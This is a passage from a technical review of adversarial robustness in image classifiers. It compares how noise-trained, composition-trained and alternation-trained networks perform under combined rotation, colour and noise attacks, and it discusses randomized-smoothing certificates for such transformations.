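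Gradient search over these parameters often did worse than random sampling. Theau and Ducoffe attribute this to the many peaks in the loss. They had to replace the usual position solver with one that provides gradients, but the two solvers gave similar errors on 1,000 images, so they don't blame the replacement. Hsiung and colleagues succeeded with gradients, but on a different task and compared with a grid, so the findings don't conflict. Theau and Ducoffe's result suggests checking any gradient attack on a few parameters against random sampling.

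Theau and Ducoffe turned to a method from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), which searches for the worst combination of geometric changes using only the model's outputs. It uses an algorithm called DIRECT and assumes that the error is Lipschitz, meaning it can't change faster than some fixed rate. DIRECT doesn't require a value for this rate. It divides the parameter range into boxes, tests the centre of each, and splits every box that would have the highest possible error for at least one value of the rate.

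Suppose the angle is the only parameter, and DIRECT starts with three intervals of 20 degrees. The errors at their centres, from left to right, are 200, 500 and 300 metres. DIRECT splits the middle interval into three and finds errors of 450, 500 and 650 metres. The next candidates are the small interval with 650 and the large one with 300, since the large one could contain a higher peak if the error can change by more than 52.5 metres per degree. DIRECT skips the interval with 200 for now because another of the same size has a higher error.

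In the landing system, this procedure excluded more than 80 percent of the search area within ten rounds. The remaining boxes don't necessarily contain the worst case, although Theau and Ducoffe write that they do. In the example, if the error can change by 100 metres per degree, it could reach 1,200 metres at the far end of the excluded interval. DIRECT returns to such intervals later, so it eventually gets arbitrarily close to the worst case, but after ten rounds the worst case could still lie in the excluded area.

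DIRECT is practical only for a handful of parameters, because the number of boxes it needs grows steeply with each added parameter. It could replace the grid in a two-stage attack, but the 3,072 noise values would still need a method such as PGD. An attacker could avoid the greedy assumption by running PGD at every angle that DIRECT tests and comparing angles by the loss after the noise is added. That would require a full noise attack for each test, and the search could still go wrong if PGD missed a failure.

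## How much protection does training against one norm give?

Many published defences train a network only against $L_\infty$ noise. Two groups have measured in detail how such networks perform when the attacker may also rotate or recolour the image. Both compare them with networks trained only on clean images.

### Noise on top of rotation and translation

Rowe and colleagues tested two published TRADES networks, a large one for CIFAR-10 and a small one for MNIST, which Zhang and colleagues had trained against $L_\infty$ noise. The attacker had the rotation, shift and noise budgets given earlier, except that the noise on MNIST could reach 0.3. The accuracies below are in percent and were measured with Adaptive Auto Attack for the noise and the grid of 300 copies for RT.

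| Attack | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | MNIST, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Noise | 53.0 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| RT | 18.5 | 25.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Union | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Noise on top of RT | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

On MNIST, training against noise gave no useful protection against RT, which alone reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent. The drop from 92.7 percent under noise to 0.01 percent under the composed attack, or one digit in 10,000, looks the most dramatic of the results, but RT alone accounts for nearly all of it.

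The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. The network loses 81 points of accuracy in total, 74 of them to the union adversary. Composition removes the other seven, which is two thirds of the accuracy that remained under the union adversary. So most of the damage comes from letting the attacker use RT at all, and a smaller part from using both changes on the same image.

The protection against noise also gets much weaker once the image has been rotated and shifted. Noise changes the label of 38 percent of the upright images that the network classifies correctly. Among images still classified correctly after the worst rotation and shift, adding noise changes the label of 81 percent. Adversarial training protected a ball around the upright image, but the composed attack searches a ball around a rotated and shifted image, which the attacker chose because the network already did poorly on it.

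Training against RT alone has the opposite weakness. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way scored 82.0 percent under RT but 0.00 percent under noise.

Training against noise lowered RT robustness in some experiments and raised it in others. In Rowe and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network scored 18.5 percent under RT, against 25.9 for the ordinary network. They also measured how far each network's output moved on 128 CIFAR-10 images. For smaller rotations and shifts, the ordinary network's typical output hardly changed, while the noise-trained network's changed more. On MNIST, the noise-trained network did very slightly better. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite, with noise training hurting on MNIST and helping a little on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained different networks, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on such details.

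### From one change to six

Hsiung and colleagues allowed the attacker more types of change. It could change hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast within the ranges given earlier (the full colour circle for hue). It could also add $L_\infty$ noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, they added the types one after another and recorded the percentage accuracy of an ordinary network, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, and one trained with Fast-AT, a version of that method that takes less computation.

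| Attack | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Fast-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 53.8 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 27.8 |
| … and saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 23.9 |
| … and rotation and brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| … and contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| … and noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The noise-trained network ends at 2.8 percent, about as low as the 3.5 percent that Rowe and colleagues found with only two types on CIFAR-10. But the ordinary network does better than both noise-trained ones in every row except the last.

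### Where the ordinary network does better

The same reversal appears on CIFAR-10. The table compares two ordinary networks with four trained against $L_\infty$ noise. FAT trains on milder adversarial examples than usual, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The semantic attack applies the five changes other than noise, in a scheduled order.

| Network | Clean | Noise (AutoAttack) | Five semantic changes | All six |
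|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, noise-trained | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary | 94.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-34, FAT | 88.1 | 51.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| WideResNet-34, AWP | 85.4 | 56.2 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

Neither the ordinary ResNet-50 nor the noise-trained one is more robust in general. Under the semantic attack, the ordinary network scores 44.2 percent and the noise-trained one 21.3 percent. When the attack also adds noise, the ordinary network falls to zero and the noise-trained one scores 3.7 percent.

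Differences in clean accuracy don't fully explain the gap. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 still gets 46 percent right and the noise-trained one 24 percent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, an ordinary network scored 68.7 percent under the semantic attack and a TRADES network scored 34.7 percent.

The success rates of the single attacks, which Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues list in their *Supplementary Material*, help to locate the weakness. These are the percentages of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on which each attack fooled the two ResNet-50s:

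| Attack | Ordinary | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Saturation | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Rotation | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Contrast | 1.6 | 8.4 |

Rotation succeeds about equally often against both networks, but brightness and contrast changes succeed several times as often against the noise-trained one. This may be because noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas of light and colour. Xie and colleagues found that noise attacks concentrate their changes in fine detail, while a colour attack makes smooth changes across the whole image. They also argue that training against noise and training against colour changes produce gradients that point in different directions. Both points fit this explanation, but they don't prove that it holds for these networks.

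Wang and colleagues provide some evidence to the contrary, since their noise training helped against most semantic attacks. But they started with a network that already had $L_\infty$ training, so they measured only the effect of adding a little more noise training. Several of their attacks, such as Gabor patterns and JPEG artefacts, also look more like pixel noise than a brightness change does. The reversal is best established for simple changes of light and colour, and I wouldn't extend it to every attack described as semantic.

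Hidden noise can also make such comparisons misleading. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that some established semantic attacks also add imperceptible noise. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such noise, so these attacks would make them look weak against semantic changes when the noise caused the errors. The five semantic changes above have one parameter each, so they cannot include hidden noise.

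### Do the rankings carry over?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Hsiung and colleagues took its top ten CIFAR-10 models for $L_\infty$ noise and ranked them again by their accuracy under composed attacks. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For n models whose two ranks differ by $d_i$ places, it is

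$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The ranking of models under AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranking under composed attacks in random order, and 0.38 with their ranking under scheduled ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.36, a typical model moves about three places between the rankings, compared with about four if the second ranking were random.

Ten models can't support a much stronger conclusion. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A rough 95 percent interval around 0.36 runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. Choosing the top ten makes the correlation less reliable, because models at the top of a leaderboard tend to have similar scores, and small differences can change their order.

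The rankings from the random-order and scheduled attacks, two versions of the same method, agreed with each other at only 0.16. If the composed ranking is that unstable, its weak agreement with AutoAttack may reflect this instability more than it reflects noise robustness. The three noise-trained WideResNets in the table rank in exactly opposite orders under noise and under the semantic attack, but with three networks this would happen by chance one time in six.

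Hsiung and colleagues conclude that evaluations inside a norm ball may be "incomplete and biased". The fall in accuracy is good evidence that they are incomplete, but the correlations are too uncertain to show that the leaderboard ranks models in the wrong order.

### Newer evaluations

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly apply one attack at a time, so they are more relevant to the union adversary than to the compositional one. Wang and colleagues started from a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network with 82.9 percent clean accuracy. Its accuracy averaged 31.1 percent over $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ noise at the usual budgets, and 35.9 percent over the 18 semantic attacks. The semantic average is a poor measure of the network's robustness, because they adjusted the semantic budgets until most attacks left this same network with between 20 and 60 percent accuracy. The noise budgets were not adjusted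 this way, and the noise average shows that training against one norm gives patchy protection even against other norms.

Talluri reports a similar pattern for ten RobustBench models trained against $L_\infty$ noise. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across several norms than under $L_\infty$ attacks, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. $L_1$ attacks consistently reduced accuracy the most. These figures are rough because the list of test budgets includes $L_\infty$ noise of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 standard, and because the abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, which is 11.2 points in the paper's results.

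Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against $L_\infty$ noise of 4/255. They used three colour attacks and three that edit the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They ran each attack on all 2,966 test images, which the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The attacks succeeded in 6,924 of about 17,800 attempts, or 39 percent.

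### How much of the fall is extra distortion?

A composed attack changes the image more than any one of its component attacks does alone, so a single attack type with a larger budget might have lowered accuracy just as much.

For noise and RT on CIFAR-10, this objection can explain at most the last seven points of lost accuracy, since the union adversary never uses more than one budget and already lowers accuracy to 10.6 percent. It probably doesn't explain all seven. When Tramèr and Boneh held the total budget fixed, mixing noise with RT still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, though the network they tested was trained against both.

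Attacks that combine five or six types of change are harder to judge because there is no split-budget experiment for them. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of the five single semantic attacks against the noise-trained ResNet-50 add up to 51.3 percent of the correctly classified images, so an attacker who picked the best one for each image could succeed on at most that share. The composed attack succeeded on 75.5 percent. At least 24 percent of these images were therefore misclassified only when changes were combined, unless the single attacks missed changes that would have fooled the model, which is possible for hue in particular.

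The same sum is inconclusive for ImageNet. The five success rates add up to 91.9 percent and the composed attack reached 85.6 percent, so the union of the five attacks could in principle have succeeded as often.

A composed attack that beats the union may do so only because it has a larger total budget, so the objection still stands. How far it holds depends on which changes the attacker combines. Brightness and contrast can both make a picture lighter, so using the two together works partly like a larger budget for one of them. A rotation and a hue shift have little in common, and a larger rotation budget would not recolour the image.

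### Does the image still show the same thing?

A fall in robust accuracy counts as a failure only if the original label is still correct. The main concern is hue, which the attack can shift to any point on the colour circle. This is a small problem on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles that come in many colours. But ImageNet has classes such as "Granny Smith" and "lemon", where a change of hue can remove the best evidence for the label or suggest another class. Hue shifts alone cut the noise-trained ImageNet network's accuracy from 62.4 to 38.1 percent, and some of those errors may be reasonable answers.

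Accuracy also falls sharply without hue changes. When Hsiung and colleagues attacked the noise-trained ResNet-50 with only brightness, contrast and noise, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.1 percent, compared with 53.5 percent under PGD noise alone. On ImageNet, the figures were 16.2 and 33.5 percent.

Even these mild changes can destroy a picture when combined, so limits that preserve the label under each change separately don't guarantee that it survives both. Take a grey aeroplane with a pixel value of 0.6 against a sky of 0.75. Brightening by 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.95, and raising the contrast by a factor of 1.3 gives 0.78 and 0.975, so either change alone leaves the aeroplane visible. Brightening first and then raising the contrast pushes both values past the maximum of 1, so clipping turns them both white and the aeroplane disappears.

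Ruined pictures can explain only some of the noise-trained ResNet-50's failures. Under the scheduled semantic attack on CIFAR-10, the network that Hsiung and colleagues trained on combined perturbations scored 66.0 percent, meaning the attack found no setting that made it misclassify those images. The noise-trained ResNet-50 scored 21.3 percent, so it failed on at least 44.7 percent of the test set where the other network succeeded. The ordinary network scored 44.2 percent against the same set of allowed changes, so ruined pictures also can't explain why the noise-trained network scored lower.

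RT seems even less likely to change an image's correct label. Networks that Rowe and colleagues trained against RT alone correctly classified 82.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 97.5 percent of MNIST digits under the worst rotation and shift on the grid. The digits were evidently still readable when the noise-trained network misclassified nearly all of them.

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people notice such changes by asking 346 participants to rate real and attacked photographs on a five-point scale for signs of modification. An attack passed if its images scored within 0.2 points of the real ones on average. None of the six attacks passed, including one that shifted only hue and saturation. The participants judged whether somebody had altered the picture, not what it showed, so a picture of a dog recolored blue could look altered even if the dog was still recognizable. Noticeable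 changes would stop an attacker whose images have to get past a human inspector, but not the pirate with the boxing match, whose viewers already know they are watching a copy.

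## Does training on combinations work?

Adversarial training works with any set A(x) that an attack can search, so a defender who expects combined changes can train on them. Suppose that for one training image, the worst noise gives a loss of 2.0, the worst rotation and translation (RT) gives 1.0, and noise on top of RT gives 3.5. The defender has four main options:

| Strategy | The network trains on | Loss |
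|---|---|---|
| Worst single type | noise, because its loss is higher | 2.0 |
| Average | noise and RT, equally weighted | 1.5 |
| Composition | noise on top of RT | 3.5 |
| Alternation | noise, RT or the combination, at random | 2.2 on average |

The first two options need every type of attack to be run on every image. Alternation picks one entry from its list for each image, and over many images it minimises the average loss across the list.

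In theory, training on compositions is the safest choice, because the composed set includes every example that noise or RT alone can produce. But training only approximates the worst example and the best network, and in experiments composition doesn't always perform best.

### Noise on top of rotation

Rowe and colleagues compared three of these options by changing A(x) in the TRADES objective. Their alternating method, TRADES_All, draws noise, RT or noise on top of RT with equal probability for each training image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, with β = 6 and Adaptive Auto Attack for the noise:

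| Trained on | Clean | Noise | RT | Union | Noise on top of RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single type | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Composition | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Alternation (TRADES_All) | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The first and third networks are almost equally good against noise alone, RT alone and the union of the two. Against the composed attack, the alternating network classifies more than twice as many images correctly. Robustness to each attack separately therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the two composed.

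The difference comes from how noise affects images that the attacker has already moved. On upright images, noise changes about 40 percent of either network's correct answers. On images still classified correctly after the worst rotation and shift, noise changes 54 percent of the alternating network's answers, 82 percent for the network trained on the worst single type, and 81 percent for a network trained on noise alone. So training on the worst single type taught the network to recognise rotated images, but protected it no better against noise on those images than training on noise alone.

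The weak result for composition training is harder to explain. The network trained on compositions does worse than the alternating one in every column, including the one for the attack it was trained on. Doubling β from 3 to 6, which should increase robustness, lowered its accuracy under composition from 25.8 to 19.4 percent. Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternating avoids over-optimising for one kind of attack.

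The training search may explain the low accuracy under noise alone. It draws ten random rotations and shifts and adds noise to the worst of them, so it almost never produces a noisy upright image, even though the composed set contains such images. This doesn't explain why the network also does worse under composition, where the test images are rotated too. Training only on the hardest examples may be difficult to get right.

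On MNIST the ranking depends on β. These are the accuracies under noise on top of RT:

| Trained on | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single type | 22.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Composition | 55.6 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Alternation (TRADES_All) | 49.5 | 58.7 | 61.7 |

Composition training does better at the two lower settings, though by only 0.6 points at β = 3. Rowe and colleagues used the same random seed for every network and report no repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The advantage of alternation over pure composition is clear only on CIFAR-10. Both methods beat training on the worst single type in all five comparisons across the two datasets, which is more reliable evidence that including some composed examples in training helps.

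### Training time and stable outputs

Alternation also takes relatively little time. On one V100 graphics processor, training on CIFAR-10 took 30 hours for alternation (TRADES_All), 35 for noise alone, 47 for composition and 50 for the worst single type. TRADES_All runs the noise attack on only two thirds of the images, and the RT search on two thirds. Training on RT alone took 21 hours on CIFAR-10, less than alternation, but 7.1 hours on MNIST, where alternation took 5.8. Rowe and colleagues' claim that alternation is also faster than training on RT alone is therefore true only for MNIST.

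Rowe and colleagues link the success of TRADES_All to the stability of its outputs. They compared each network's output scores on 128 CIFAR-10 images before and after rotations and shifts of different sizes, with and without noise from ten steps of PGD. Among the networks with some resistance to noise, TRADES_All had the most stable outputs in both tests, and larger rotations and shifts did not make them much less stable.

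Stability under RT isn't enough. The network trained only on RT hardly changed its outputs for small rotations and shifts, yet it scored zero under the composed attack. Rowe and colleagues conclude that a network needs strong stability under RT, but too much may reduce its robustness to noise.

They tested this explanation on only one batch of images and one training run per network. The measure also depends on the scale of the outputs, so halving all of a network's scores would halve every measured change without altering any decisions. The TRADES objective also penalises changes in the output, so stable outputs may show only that the training succeeded, without explaining why alternation succeeded where composition did not. A stronger test would correct for scale and check, over many training runs, whether stability predicts composed accuracy.

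### Training on six types

Hsiung and colleagues train against noise and five semantic changes with a method they call generalized adversarial training (GAT). It uses the usual min-max objective, with the composed set in place of the norm ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_6}L\big(\theta,\,T_{\pi(6)}(\cdots T_{\pi(1)}(x;\delta_{\pi(1)})\cdots;\delta_{\pi(6)}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

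Here $\delta_k$ is the setting of perturbation type k, within its budget, and π is the order. Component-wise PGD approximates the maximum with seven steps per type. The GAT-f version picks a random order for each batch of images, and GAT-fs uses the learned schedule. The attack always applies all six changes, even if the first one fools the network, because otherwise the network would get too little training on the later ones.

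GAT starts from a network that resists $L_\infty$ noise. Hsiung and colleagues found that training from scratch was unstable and mostly gave lower clean accuracy. Rowe and colleagues started from random weights, so starting from a robust network might have helped their composition-trained network. The two groups also differ on the loss. In the fine-tuned GAT networks, the plain min-max loss gave higher robust accuracy than the TRADES loss.

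The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in percent, with scheduled orders for the combined attacks:

| Network | Clean | Noise (AutoAttack) | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GAT-f | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50, GAT-fs | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| WideResNet-34, GAT-f | 83.4 | 40.0 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| WideResNet-34, GAT-fs | 83.2 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 21.9 |

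No baseline scored above 3.7 percent against all six types. The baselines include two networks trained against any change with a small LPIPS distance, a much broader set than an $L_\infty$ ball. Both scored 2.5 percent, so training with a broad measure of visual similarity was no substitute for training on these particular changes.

GAT gains most against the five semantic changes, where the noise-trained ResNet-50 scored only 21.3 percent. The gain is smaller, about nine points, when the attacker combines PGD noise with hue and saturation changes. GAT-f on the ResNet-50 then scores 39.9 percent, and the noise-trained model scores 30.8. This gain comes with weaker protection against PGD noise alone, where GAT-f scores 42.7 percent and the noise-trained model scores 53.5.

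The two GAT versions are less accurate than the noise-trained ResNet-50, by about five points on clean images and seven to ten points under AutoAttack. A defender who expects only faint noise would do better with ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, GAT-f raised accuracy under all six attack types from 2.8 to 11.8 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 62.4 to 60.0. On SVHN, however, the GAT networks scored higher on clean images than a TRADES network, at about 93.5 percent compared with 90.3.

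Training also takes a lot of computation. On eight V100 processors, GAT-f took 16 hours for the ResNet-50 and 28 for the WideResNet-34, while GAT-fs took 28 and 55. For the ResNet-50, the learned schedule therefore raised accuracy under the full attack by three points and added about 100 processor-hours. For the WideResNet-34, it raised accuracy by less than two points and added over 200. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours, even with random orders. These figures exclude training the noise-resistant network that GAT starts from.

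### Would random combinations do?

Much of the training computation goes into searching for the worst setting of each change. Hsiung and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation. It applies semantic changes to the training images in advance, at random strengths and in random order, then runs ordinary adversarial training on the results. Starting from a TRADES network, this raised accuracy under the five semantic changes from 8.1 to 47.5 percent. GAT-f reached 67.8 percent on the same architecture, so random combinations achieved about two thirds of the gain. Under all six types, they achieved less than half of the gain, reaching 9.8 percent compared with 20.1 percent for GAT-f.

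The search seems to matter most when the combination includes noise. Random brightness and rotation values cover a small range of settings fairly well, and the network can learn from examples near the worst one. But this training fixed the changes in advance, whereas GAT adjusts them to the network's current weaknesses throughout training.

### How hard was the test?

Hsiung and colleagues evaluated the GAT networks on the same six types of change used in training, with the same budgets and almost the same attack. The evaluation attack takes ten steps per type instead of the seven used in training, and it can revise the order up to five times. Good results therefore show that the training worked for this family of combinations, but not how the networks would handle a change outside it, such as a blur, a shift or the pixel-sliding flow that Jordan and colleagues studied.

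The attack's use of PGD for the noise stage may also overstate GAT's robustness. On SVHN, GAT-fs scored 54.1 percent against PGD noise and 38.2 against AutoAttack, a drop of 16 points. The TRADES network dropped nine points, from 53.3 to 44.2. GAT-fs is therefore slightly ahead of TRADES under PGD noise but six points behind under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Some of its lead under all six types, 28.2 percent compared with 10.6, could also disappear if the noise stage used a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is about the same for GAT and ordinary adversarial training, so the concern is smaller there.

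Even a network trained on combined attacks is weaker against them than its results on the separate attacks suggest. AutoAttack noise fooled GAT-f on 53.0 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the five semantic changes together fooled it on 19.8 percent. An attacker who could use either attack on each image, but not both, would therefore succeed on at most 72.8 percent, the sum of the two rates. Combining all six types fooled the network on 77.1 percent, even though this attack used PGD noise, which is weaker than AutoAttack's. So at least four percent of the images were misclassified only when noise and semantic changes were combined, unless the separate attacks missed some failures.

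### Can a network put the parts together itself?

The number of combinations grows so quickly that a defender would rather train on single changes and have the network handle their combinations. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether networks can do this. They trained networks on each dataset's original images and on six copies, each with one corruption: a contrast change, a blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a rotation by 90 degrees or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 unseen compositions of two to six of these corruptions.

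Every image in a test set gets the same corruptions in the same order, and no attacker adapts them to the network. The results therefore measure how well training on the component corruptions generalises to their combinations, but not robust accuracy against an adversary.

Mason and colleagues compared three methods on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces. The simplest trains one network on all seven versions. The second adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for giving the same image similar internal representations under different corruptions. The third, a modular method, trains a network on clean images, freezes it, and then trains a small module for each corruption. Each module learns to turn the internal representation of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one. For an image that is blurred and inverted, the system switches on the blur and inversion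 modules.

All three methods came close to their clean accuracy on single corruptions. The first two also did far better than chance on pairs and fairly well on triples, but rarely beat chance on five or six corruptions. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a picture with six corruptions may be unrecognisable. But inverting colours and rotating by 90 degrees destroy no information, and neither method matched its clean accuracy even on pairs of such reversible changes.

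The modular networks had the highest average accuracy in every group of compositions except pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training was slightly ahead. Contrastive training otherwise improved little on the simplest method. On the handwritten characters, the networks whose representations changed least under single corruptions were no better at compositions, so stability under each change separately may not carry over to their combination.

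The modular method is hard to use as a defence because it must be told which corruptions are present, and an attacker won't disclose them. It is also sensitive to where the modules are placed. Mason and colleagues chose the layer for each module by its accuracy on single corruptions after five passes through the data, and different random seeds led to different choices. They ran three seeds and present the one they considered most instructive. With another seed, the modular networks did substantially worse on faces. The experiment is good evidence that one large network doesn't automatically learn to undo changes one by one, but weaker evidence that modules are the solution.

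### Recent training against several attacks

Composite training has spread to other tasks, such as object detection in *PBCAT* (2025). For image classifiers, several recent methods train against many attack types, but their main results are averages or unions across those attacks, which provide little evidence about robustness to compositions.

Wang and colleagues train on 21 attacks and treat the choice of the next attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An attack earns a high reward R if training on it has recently reduced its own loss and the losses on other attacks. Its score is

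$$\exp(\alpha R)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}$$

where n is the number of times the method has chosen this attack, N is the total number of choices and α controls the weight of the reward. The second term favours attacks that the method has rarely tried. Attacks with higher scores are more likely to come next.

On CIFAR-10, this bandit method reached an average robust accuracy of 51.8 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for choosing attacks at random and 51.5 percent for averaging over all 21 attacks at every step. The bandit's advantage is small, given standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points over five runs. Averaging took about 47,000 seconds, while the bandit and random choice took about 2,400. Sampling one attack at a time therefore saves most of the time and loses almost no average robust accuracy, which supports the idea behind TRADES_All.

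The score is a weighted average over 21 separate attacks, so it does not measure robustness to a union or a composition of attacks. A network can have a good average but a much lower score against the union, as the one in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* does.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on different tasks, such as $L_\infty$ noise and $L_2$ noise. It keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, late in training, regularly restarts the copies from that average. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the version for two norms reached 46.2 percent accuracy under $L_\infty$ noise and 65.1 percent under $L_2$ noise. The paper reports 55.7 percent as "union" robustness, but this is the mean of the two scores. A true union score can't exceed the lower of the two, 46.2 percent. RAMP, an earlier method,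 has a lower mean of 51.9 percent but reached 48.3 percent under $L_\infty$ noise, so it could rank above *Generalist++* on a true union score.

*S2O* reports accuracy under a true union of $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ noise. Its method penalizes correlations among the network's weights. Adding this penalty to RAMP raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.1 to 37.5 percent at the larger budgets and from 59.1 to 59.9 percent at the smaller ones. Each of these scores is within 0.1 points of the network's accuracy under the single most damaging norm, so the network also resisted the other two norms on almost every image it classified correctly under that one. A compositional adversary would add all three kinds of noise to the same image, and a network with the same union score could still misclassify many of those images.

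## Can robustness to combinations be proved?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, so true robust accuracy is at least that high. Most certificates for combined changes use randomized smoothing.

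### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every image within an $L_2$ distance of

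$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, a simpler and slightly more cautious radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 930 of 1,000 noisy copies as "cat". The true probability $p_A$ is then at least 0.90 with 99.9 percent confidence. This gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, which is more than the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If the lower limit on $p_A$ were 0.5 or less, there would be no certificate.

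The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. The classifier f labels at least 90 percent of the first cloud "cat". In the worst case, the copies it labels differently all lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. Even then, an attack δ lowers the share of "cat" labels only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is 75 percent for an attack of size 0.3 and 50 percent for one of size 0.64.

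This argument uses only f's answers, so it works for any model, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out. But the certificate applies to g, which needs many runs of f for each prediction, and f must still recognise noisy images.

### Changes that add up

Additive noise suits this method because the attacker's change δ and the defender's random noise ε sum to δ + ε, so the attack only shifts the centre of the noise distribution. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends the theorem to any transformation whose parameters add when it is applied twice. The smoothed classifier then randomises the parameters instead of the pixels.

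If an image wraps around at its edges, σ is 10 pixels and $p_A$ is 0.9, the classifier is robust to every shift of up to 12.8 pixels. This guarantee covers a shift of 10 pixels to the right or 10 pixels down, but not both together, because the combined distance is 14.1 pixels.

Rotations of pixel images don't add up exactly, because the software interpolates each time. Two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one rotation of 30 degrees. Half-pixel shifts have the same problem, because they average neighbouring pixels. If a row of black pixels contains one white pixel of value 1, two half-pixel shifts spread it over three places, with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas a single one-pixel shift keeps it intact. The two results are 0.61 apart in $L_2$.

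Fischer and colleagues smooth the classifier twice. The inner layer adds pixel noise, which makes the classifier resist small interpolation errors, and the outer layer applies random rotations. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

### Brightness with contrast

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a looser condition than adding up. They call a transformation φ resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with a combined setting:

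$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta)=\phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta))$$

The combined setting $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)$ must change smoothly with β and be different for every β, but it needn't be the sum of α and β. Brightness followed by contrast meets this condition. Li and colleagues write the pair as $e^k(x+b)$, where b is the brightness change and $e^k$ the contrast factor. Applying it twice gives

$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big)$$

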